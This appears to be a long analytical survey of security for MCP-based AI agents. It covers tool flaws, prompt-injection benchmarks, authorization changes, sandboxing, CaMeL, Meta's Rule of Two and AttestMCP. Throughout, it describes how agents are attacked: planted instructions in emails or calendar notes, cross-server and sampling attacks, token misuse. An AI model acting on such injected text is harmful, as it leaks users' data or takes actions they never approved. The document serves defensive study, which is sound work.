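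MCP Inspector is a program from the makers of MCP that developers use to test their servers. It has a page that opens in the browser and a helper program that starts the server. Before version 0.14.1, the helper did not check who was sending it requests. Oligo Security found that if a developer visited a malicious website while Inspector was running, the site could send requests to the helper through the developer's browser and run commands on the developer's computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4. The June 2025 fix made the helper require a secret token and check which site a request came from.

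Nobody disputed that this was a flaw. In April 2026, however, OX Security argued that the local-launch design was itself unsafe, because any product that let outside input reach the command would run an attacker's program. Cornelißen notes that Langflow was among the affected products. Anthropic declined to change the design because it considered the behaviour expected and held developers responsible for checking their input.

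Anthropic's position is sound for a desktop application whose user writes the settings, because that user can already run any program on the computer and gains no new power by starting one through MCP. The position is weaker for a website where customers add their own servers, because the command then runs on the website's machine. A developer could easily mistake the launch setting for an ordinary connection setting, like a web address, and let customers edit it.

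OX Security's stronger claim, that the protocol itself is at fault, doesn't quite follow. Every program that starts other programs has this property, and MCP would lose a useful feature without it. But the makers of the official libraries could reduce the danger for everyone, for example by letting the libraries start only programs on a list the developer has approved. Developers who need unusual commands would have some extra work, but that seems reasonable, since many separate products would otherwise each have to implement the check correctly.

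### Reachable and exploitable

The counts of exposed servers vary with the date, the method and the kind of server. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet. It checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 returned their list of tools without requiring a login. The two surveys of 2026 confirmed about 8,000 and 640 live servers.

The scanning company Censys counted 466 reachable Langflow servers in May 2025. Sysdig reported in a 2026 post that about 7,000 were under attack through CVE-2026-33017. Censys counted servers that answered a scan, while Sysdig's figure covers servers that attackers had targeted, so the two can't be compared to measure growth, and neither shows how many servers were broken into.

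A reachable server may be running a fixed version, or may not use the feature that contains the flaw. The Agent2Agent flaw, for example, was exploitable only if the owner had turned on two settings. A server may also hold nothing of value or run in an isolated environment. Some of the vulnerable machines that a scan finds are decoys that companies such as Sysdig and VulnCheck set up.

Internet scans can also miss tools that are open to attack. MCP Inspector ran on developers' own computers, where no scan would have found it, but a website could still reach it through the browser.

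MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry "Discover AI Agent Configuration" covers learning what an agent is connected to, including its tool definitions. A separate entry, "AI Agent Tool Invocation", covers getting an agent to use its tools for the attacker. A public module for Metasploit, a penetration-testing toolkit, uses one of October's Langflow flaws only for discovery. It gets the list of tools without credentials and runs no code. The list may be harmless, or it may show an attacker that the server can search a customer database.

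### 3,405 tools put to the test

A server can be patched and locked down while the tools behind it are full of flaws. In October 2026, Ananto and colleagues tested for such flaws with ToFu, a fuzzing program that sends a tool many hostile inputs and monitors its behavior. Ordinary fuzzing looks mostly for crashes, so it would miss a tool that reads a private file and returns its contents.

ToFu tests whether each tool behaves as its description states. If a tool is described as opening files within a workspace, opening one anywhere else counts as a violation. A language model reads the tool's definition, selects suitable checks from a fixed set of 74 and drafts some initial inputs. ToFu then varies the inputs for a minute per tool without further use of the model, and checks which files the tool opened, which addresses it contacted or whether it accepted something it should have refused.

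From 13,875 records of MCP projects, the researchers were able to install and run 273 servers, which offered 3,405 tools. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The team manually rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253 verified bugs. These affected 343 tools on 118 servers. There were more affected tools than bugs because a mistake in shared code can affect several tools.

| Type of bug | Number | What it could allow |
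|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returning hostile text that might run as code in a web page |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reaching files outside the intended folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Adding false entries to the tool's logs |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Making the server contact an address it shouldn't |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Sending out data that should stay private |
| Command injection | 3 | Running commands on the computer |
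| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Leaving data behind after the tool has finished |

*Bugs verified by Ananto and colleagues.*

More than two-thirds of the bugs (173 of 253) were reflected output or log injection. These matter less in most settings, because they do harm only if another program mishandles the text. The 64 path traversal bugs are more worrying, because many users install a file tool expecting it to access only one folder.

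During the tests, one tool deleted files outside its workspace, one shut down terminal sessions it hadn't opened, and another started new processes without limit. The researchers had to run the tests in an isolated environment to protect their own machine.

The 118 servers are 43% of those tested, but that share is not an estimate for MCP servers in general. The team kept only projects that had at least ten stars on GitHub, were written in Python or JavaScript, and worked without special accounts. These criteria excluded many tools that connect to mailboxes and company systems. The 343 tools with bugs are 10% of 3,405, but the true share may be higher. Only about 1,500 tools ran at all in each of three repeat tests, and the tests can miss bugs in a tool that stops at a login screen.

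ToFu also missed 13 real bugs, which the researchers found by switching on all 74 checks for every tool. Five of these were in one WordPress server that would fetch any address it received. Five other methods, including conventional code scanners and a review by Claude Sonnet 5, together flagged 198 of the 273 servers, including all but eight of ToFu's 118. However, they often flagged those servers for a different reason, and many of their warnings concerned code that no hostile input could reach.

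One difference between ToFu and a rival system was what counted as a flaw. The rival system counted it as a successful attack when a tool for running AppleScript, Apple's automation language, ran a command that read a system file. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because the tool's description says it runs scripts. ToFu's result is more useful to a developer looking for bugs to fix, but the tool should still concern someone deciding whether to connect it to an agent that reads email.

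ToFu sends its inputs straight to a tool, so the study does not measure how often a model would pass on a hostile value. ToFu also tests tools one at a time, unlike SCAN-MCP, which looked for dangerous sequences. Ananto and colleagues did find that six orchestration frameworks could mistake text that a model had merely repeated for a real tool call. They therefore advise that tools treat every argument as untrusted.

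### Are these just old software flaws?

Almost every fault in this history is of a type that predates language models. Programmers have known for decades about missing logins, SQL injection and file paths that lead out of a folder, and how to prevent them. The attackers were often familiar too. Trend Micro describes cryptocurrency miners getting in through a Langflow flaw, and says similar groups had spent years attacking other kinds of exposed server. Clark says none of JADEPUFFER's individual techniques was new.

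For the attacks on Langflow, this view is mostly right. An outsider using CVE-2025-3248 or CVE-2026-33017 didn't have to deceive a model, so a better-behaved model wouldn't have helped. Faster patching, proper login checks and less exposure to the internet would have stopped the attacks. AI mainly made Langflow a more attractive target, because it was a fashionable product that companies installed in a hurry and filled with keys.

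The tool bugs are different because a model can carry an attacker's text to a program the attacker cannot contact. For example, before agents, a path traversal bug in a file tool would hardly have mattered on a laptop that accepts no connections from the internet, because only the laptop's owner chose the paths. When an agent calls the tool after reading a web page, the page's author may be choosing them. The LangChain flaw that leaked secrets could also be reached through a model, using fields in its reply.

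A developer who ranks bugs by whether a stranger can connect to the program will put both bugs near the bottom. The fix is conventional. The file tool has to refuse any path outside its folder, which works wherever the input came from.

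## By December 2026: limits on what a tool call can do

Few tools can be limited by a rule as simple as keeping a file tool inside its folder. The meeting assistant's mail tool has to accept new addresses because users sometimes want to write to someone new. Developers therefore also set limits in the model, in prompts to the user, in account permissions, around the running program and in the protocol. An attacker can get in through the text the model reads, the orchestrator or the tool's code. Each limit helps against attacks through some of these routes but does little against the others.

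### Models trained to resist

Developers protect a model against hostile text by attacking it with planted instructions during training and rewarding it for sticking to the user's task. This defence inconveniences users very little, because they have nothing to configure and lose no tools.

Published scores depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack got past Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, these rates would be about 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100. The measured rates rise more slowly, which suggests that some of the test scenarios were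 much easier to break than others. Attackers can often make many attempts at almost no cost, for example by emailing 100 employees and varying the text each time.

An attack's success depends on the setting as much as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but did far worse when it controlled a computer through its screen. Extra safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a sharp improvement in the next generation, based on a benchmark of 19 scenarios that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute.

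| Model and setting | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 0% | 0% (200 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 19-scenario benchmark | 0.1% | Near zero (100 attempts) |

*How often attacks succeeded. The tests differ, so the rows don't form a ranking.*

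OpenAI reports separate failure rates for attacks typed by the user and attacks that come in through tools. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with a model trained to find them. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool results succeeded 3.77% of the time. The direct-attack rate therefore greatly understates the risk for an agent that reads email.

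Developers' summaries can also be more favorable than their detailed results. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the documentation gave this little prominence. These claims can both be true, because Mythos 5 ranked between two earlier models on Anthropic's coding and screen-control tests, which means it did worse than one of them.

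Models have kept improving since then. In September 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a jailbreak is a user's attempt to bypass a model's rules, so this is little evidence of how well the model resists text hidden in a tool's results. None of these results covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

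### Asking the user first

An approval prompt also protects against hostile text, because a person can refuse a call before the orchestrator runs it. MCP's designers recommend such prompts, but the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles", according to its own documentation, which the NSA quotes.

The main drawback of approval prompts is that they demand the user's attention. Most developers in Anthropic's study let a clearly dangerous command through when it came among ordinary requests, as a real attacker's would. A user who has approved 40 harmless calls that morning has learned that the agent keeps working when they approve.

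Asking users for approval less often should help if the remaining prompts come at the right moments. An application could let a trusted calendar server's search run without a prompt and ask only before the assistant sends or deletes something. In the GitHub attack of May 2025, the agent could still have read the private repositories without asking under that policy, but it would have stopped for approval before publishing the pull request. To be useful, the prompt would have needed to show the text about to become public. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the prompt came at the right moment but failed because the stolen messages were off the edge of the screen.

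Tools can also request confirmation from the user. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server can respond to a call by requesting more input, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to have users confirm queries that would delete data, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A legitimate tool can use such requests to protect its user even when the application approves every call, as Zapier tried to do with ChatGPT plugins. A malicious tool will omit the request or make it misleading.

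### Smaller permissions

Least privilege reduces what an attacker can reach, whether they misled the model, broke into the orchestrator or wrote the tool. If the meeting assistant's calendar token is read-only, for example, none of these attackers can use it to delete meetings.

The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that tools for health or financial records have tighter controls than tools for public data such as weather. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with few rights even for traffic inside its own network. An attacker who copies such a token from a server has little time to use it.

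Few people choose narrower permissions. About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server turn on its read-only mode, according to a Model Context Protocol blog post about the labels that servers attach to their tools. Many of the others presumably need their agents to write code, but some probably never looked at the setting, which is a reason to make the restrictive option the default.

These limits make some legitimate tasks fail until someone grants more access. Existing permissions are also often too coarse. A mail service may offer permission to send mail but no permission to send it only to colleagues, so the orchestrator has to enforce that restriction. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator is then limited only by the coarse permission and can send mail to anyone.

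### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox restricts what a running program can open or change. It mainly protects against malicious or badly written tool code. The NSA advises running each tool in its own sandbox, using the isolation features built into Windows and Linux, and denying the tool access to files or internal networks it doesn't need. A calendar server in such a sandbox can't read private keys elsewhere on the computer, even if its publisher adds code to steal them in the next version.

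A sandbox does not stop a tool from misusing access it legitimately has. The postmark-mcp package, for example, stole messages using the mail access it needed to work.

Network limits restrict the next step, sending data out. The NSA recommends a proxy that allows outgoing requests only to listed addresses and only by permitted methods. This would stop a tool from contacting an unlisted server, but it would not have prevented the GitHub or Claude Cowork leaks, which both went out through services the agent was allowed to use. Administrators can narrow the list to particular accounts or operations on an approved site, but then they have more rules to maintain and legitimate jobs break more often.

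Companies can limit incoming connections too. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes an early version of a tunnel that connects Claude to servers inside a private network, so the company doesn't have to expose them to the internet. A stranger scanning for open servers wouldn't find these, but could still try to reach a Claude user's tools through the model by emailing the user.

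### MCP's authorization rules

Authorization determines who may call a tool and with what rights. It protects the tools from direct callers, such as strangers who find an open server on the internet. The first version of MCP had no authorization rules, and each later version changed them.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None: developers had to devise their own |
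| 26 March 2025 | A common framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Tokens meant for one server only |
| 25 November 2025 | A new way for applications to identify themselves |
| 28 July 2026 | Checks on who issued a code, and a plan to remove the older way of registering applications in some future version |

*Based on Dhamsania's summary of the protocol's changes.*

The June 2025 change matters most to a user with several servers. Suppose the meeting assistant has a token that both the calendar server and the mail server accept. A malicious calendar server could present the token it receives to the mail server. Under the June rules, the assistant must name the intended server when it requests a token, and the issuing service records that name in the token. The mail server must then reject a token issued for the calendar server.

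A related rule bans token passthrough. If the calendar server needs data from another service, it must obtain its own token instead of forwarding the user's. With a forwarded token, the second service couldn't distinguish calls by the user's application from calls by the calendar server, and its records would be wrong. A server that forwards whatever it receives would also let a thief use a stolen token somewhere its issuer never intended. Obtaining a separate token requires an extra exchange of credentials and more work, so developers are tempted to forward the user's token instead.

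The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol also protects applications that use several sign-in services. A malicious service could trick such an application into handing over a code that an honest one had issued. Applications must now check the issuer's name before exchanging a code for a token, and can't reuse one issuer's credentials with another. Three years earlier, Salt Labs had found ChatGPT plugins failing at similar checks.

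Authorization as a whole is still optional, and the latest draft includes advice for servers that don't use it. Dhamsania points out that servers from MCP's first year probably still rely on assumptions that later versions dropped. No version of the rules deals with the malicious calendar note, because that attack uses the right user's valid token at the right server.

### What the stateless design leaves to developers

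In July 2026 MCP dropped the sessions that had linked one request to the next. Every request now includes what the server needs to process it, so a company can run many copies of a server and send each request to any of them.

Requests now carry the tool's name in a header, a label that network equipment can read without opening the message. This helps security because a company's gateway can refuse every call to "send mail" from a particular application. Checking the recipient is harder. Servers can have chosen arguments copied into headers too, but under the Model Context Protocol draft they are not supposed to do this with passwords or personal information, because every machine along the way can read headers. Email addresses are personal information, so the client, the tool or a gateway that opens the message has to check the recipient.

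A handle is a reference, such as a shopping basket's number, that a server gives the model to pass back on later calls. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation might steal or plant a handle, and calls a handle obtained this way a valid credential.

Whether that is true depends on the server. The draft advises servers that require a login to treat a handle only as a name and to check on every call whether the caller may use it, so a thief who presents someone else's basket number gets nothing. On a server without a login, the handle is the only protection, and the draft recommends making it long, random and short-lived. This design guidance is not binding, so Kale is right that the work has moved to developers. A developer who used to check identity once per session now has to do it on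 every request, and the protocol will not produce a visible failure if they forget.

Kale describes a second new risk in MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server display interactive pages inside the assistant. If a tool stores text from strangers and shows it on such a page without cleaning it, a script in that text could run there. The page runs in an isolated frame, which limits the damage. Websites have long had this flaw, and developers can prevent it here with the same methods.

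### Why tool annotations are only hints

Annotations are a server's own labels for its tools. Four of them concern risk: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. A client could use them to decide when to ask the user for approval. If a tool is unlabelled, clients are supposed to assume the riskier answer to each of these questions.

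An MCP server can annotate a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original design discussion, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much to trust it.

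The maintainers' post on the Model Context Protocol blog adds that a label doesn't make a model any better at resisting planted instructions. A label also can't describe the danger of combining tools, since a tool that searches email is harmless or risky depending on what else the agent can do. Because a label enforces nothing, the maintainers write, anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

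This reasoning is sound, and it implies that a client can safely believe an unknown server that calls its own tool destructive, but should disregard a claim that the tool is harmless. The client should already assume the worst about the tool, so the server's label could only make it less cautious.

The maintainers were considering five proposals for more labels, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. With better labels, a client could detect that the agent had read a stranger's text and from then on require approval for anything that sends data out. That would address Willison's lethal trifecta across the whole session, which is where it arises. This approach would work best inside a company that runs both the client and the servers. Elsewhere, the client would need another way to tell which labels are true.

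### CaMeL: planning before reading

The defences so far use one model both to read untrusted text and to choose the next tool call. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that separates these tasks. The researchers came mainly from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find this week's budget meeting and email its time to Priya. A first model, the privileged one, reads the user's request and the tool definitions but never the contents of the calendar. It writes a short program that searches the calendar for the budget meeting, gets the time, looks up Priya's address in the contacts, and emails her the time. Text in the invitation cannot influence this program, because the model finishes writing it before any tool runs.

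Ordinary software then runs the program step by step, recording where each value came from and who may see it. If the time is only in the invitation's notes, the program passes the notes to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type, in this case a time. Before sending the email, the software checks it against a written policy. The policy might require that the recipient's address come from the user or their contacts and that the recipient be allowed to see the information, both of which are true for Priya.

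Suppose the notes contain an instruction to mail the user's schedule to an outsider. The instruction may completely control the quarantined model's output, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step that mails a schedule. At worst, the model returns a false time, which Priya then receives. If the user had instead asked the assistant to email "whoever the notes mention", the address would have come from a stranger's text, and the software would detect this and refuse or ask the user.

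This is close to Hardy's 1988 remedy, in which a reference to a file included the right to write to it. It identifies whose words led to a request, which the orchestrator in the first section couldn't do. The protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is or how many times the attacker tries.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in the revised version of the study, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. It also typically used almost three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. The additional failures tend to be on tasks where the agent has to read something before it can plan, such as "do what the email from my manager asks". Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that requires the user's approval too often brings back approval fatigue.

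CaMeL protects only against text that arrives as data. The privileged model reads the tool definitions, so a poisoned description could still shape the program it writes. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the orchestrator or in a tool's code would bypass the design.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, is a much simpler guideline that needs no new software. It limits an agent to two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should approve its actions.

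The list resembles Willison's trifecta, but Meta's third property also includes changing things, so the rule covers an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them. The meeting assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' invitations, has access to a private calendar and sends email. It could run without supervision if it ignored invitations from outside the company, or if it only drafted the email for the user to send.

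Willison objected soon afterwards that two properties can be enough for harm. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things might do damage without access to private data, for example by posting abuse under its owner's name. The rule is therefore more useful for spotting the worst designs than for showing that a design is safe.

Meta gave no figures for how many tasks the rule prevents. The nearest measurement is in *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), which tested different levels of separation between an agent's MCP servers. With no separation, agents completed 94.2% of tasks and 61.3% of attacks across servers succeeded. When data could move between servers only with the user's permission, agents completed 87.4% of tasks and 31.7% of attacks succeeded. A complete ban on such movement cut successful attacks to 8.7%, but it also cut completed tasks to 61.8%. A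 full ban prevents ordinary work such as reading a settings file with one server and querying a database with another.

### AttestMCP

The same study, from January 2026, proposes an extension to MCP called AttestMCP. Maloyan and Namiot found three weaknesses in the protocol's early specification. A server could claim any ability without proof. It could also use sampling, a feature that lets servers ask the client's model to generate text, and present its request as if the user had written it. Nothing separated one server from another.

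AttestMCP gives each server a signed certificate, issued by a company such as Anthropic or Cursor, that lists what the server may do. Every message carries a code that proves which server sent it and a time limit that prevents anyone from replaying it. The client marks text that a server supplied through sampling and asks the user before data moves between servers.

To test it, the researchers ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on five servers, including one they had built to be hostile. They adapted most of the scenarios from InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

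| Type of attack | Tools called directly | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| From one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

*Attack success rates reported by Maloyan and Namiot.*

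The extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each message, or 2.4 once the client had stored a server's certificate. A model usually takes at least half a second to respond, so users wouldn't notice.

The fall from 52.8% to 12.4% is large but probably overstates the proposal's benefit. By default, AttestMCP asks the user before data moves between servers, and 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded in the separate test of that setting. The 8.7% in the table exactly matches the result for a complete ban, under which agents completed 61.8% of tasks. The study doesn't explain the match. The headline figure may therefore combine the security of the ban with the convenience of the default.

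The researchers also assumed that users read every permission request carefully, though they acknowledge that people may click "Allow" out of habit. A user who always does so has no separation between servers. The researchers did not test attackers specifically trying to bypass AttestMCP. All three models date from 2024, so today's models would probably start from a lower rate.

The overall attack success rates for MCP (52.8%) and direct calls (26.4%) aren't directly comparable, because the MCP figure includes sampling attacks, which have no equivalent without MCP. But attacks also succeeded more often with MCP on each of the three types that can be compared, by 17 to 42 percentage points. With five servers connected, one of them hostile, attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time. Dhamsania attributes this figure to Unit 42 and applies it to any five connected servers. Leaving out the hostile server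 makes ordinary use sound far more dangerous than the experiment did.

The July 2026 release notes don't mention capability certificates or signed messages. They do deprecate sampling, though it will keep working for at least a year. Deprecating it should eventually eliminate the type of attack that had succeeded most often, without any cryptography.

### Scanners that disagree

A scanner checks a server for poisoned descriptions, flawed code or missing logins, either before or after installation. It can help with tool definitions and tool code and costs little to run, but a clean result is hard to interpret.

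Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with five other methods. The other methods flagged 88 servers where ToFu had found no confirmed bug, and missed eight servers where it had. At least one method flagged 206 of the 273 servers, so a company that installed only unflagged servers would have 67 to choose from.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a code scanner looks for dangerous code while ToFu reports only behaviour it has observed. Tool descriptions are especially hard to scan, since harmless ones contain instructions too. The NSA names four scanning programs and recommends regularly searching a company's own network for unapproved or unprotected servers. That is a good use for scanners, because whether a server requires a login has a definite answer.

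### Two sets of government guidance

Two official guides appeared within weeks of each other in spring 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance from six agencies cited earlier, is for organisations deciding how much to hand over to agents. CISA (2026) summarises its advice as fitting agents into existing risk management, denying them broad access to sensitive data and critical systems, using several layers of defence, and monitoring them continuously. The NSA, one of the six agencies, then published its own guide to MCP in May, which refers readers to the joint guidance for general advice.

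The NSA guide is for the people who configure the software. In the case of the meeting assistant, a manager following the joint guidance would ask whether an agent should send email unsupervised at all. An engineer following the NSA guide would put the mail server in a sandbox, send its traffic through a proxy, sign its messages, and log the exact arguments of every call and the identity behind it. An investigator would have little besides these logs to help reconstruct an attack across several agents, though the logs don't prevent one.

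The NSA is also more critical of the protocol. Based on the November 2025 version, it finds that MCP spread faster than its security model developed, and that safety depends on the discipline of whoever builds each server. The July revision has since removed the sessions that worried the NSA and tightened the rules on credentials, but authorization is still optional and developers must still set up their own sandboxes and logs.

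The NSA guide's weaker advice includes scanning tool results for forbidden keywords, which would have done little against the EchoLeak email because it read like a request to a colleague. The guide gives no measurements for any of its recommendations, so readers can't tell from it that a network limit will usually work when a keyword filter fails.

### Model, protocol or permissions?

Maloyan and Namiot argue that MCP's weaknesses are in its architecture, so the protocol has to change and fixing individual servers will never be enough. Their best evidence is that the same attacks succeeded more often through MCP than through direct calls. Changing the protocol can also improve thousands of servers at once, as MCP's rule on tokens for a single server did, at least for the servers that followed it.

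MCP's maintainers reply, in effect, that a protocol only carries messages. It can establish which server sent a message, but not what the server's code does or whether the user would have wanted the call. AttestMCP's results support them. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to instructions in content that an honest server had properly retrieved, and accept that no protocol can fix that.

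For those attacks, a better model is the obvious remedy, and the results of 2026, such as the failure of all 720 attacks on Claude Code, have strengthened the case for it considerably. Whether it is still worth giving up 7% of tasks for CaMeL, let alone a third for complete separation, depends on how much harm a single failure could do. A near-zero success rate for known attacks is good enough for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it is harder to accept for one that can move money, because an attacker needs only one success and can study the model for as long as they like.

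In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) approach the dispute by asking, for each attack, who could stop it earliest and who could contain it if that failed. They divide responsibility among six layers, from the model's developer to the registry. They find that existing defences cluster around the tools and leave gaps in the application that runs the model, in the network connection and in the supply chain. They assigned responsibility by judging who has the necessary authority and information, and did not test which assignment works best. But their approach fits the cases in this history better than any single remedy does. The remedy for LangGraph's SQL injection flaw was a patch from its developers, for the fake Postmark server it was a registry that checked names, and for the GitHub leak it was a token limited to one repository.

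Permissions deserve priority where an organisation has to choose, because they still limit the damage when the model, the protocol or a tool fails. Anthropic and OpenAI can train a model to distrust a calendar note, and MCP's maintainers can make sure that a token works at only one server, but they can't set these permissions, because only the people deploying the meeting assistant know that it never needs to email anyone outside the company.
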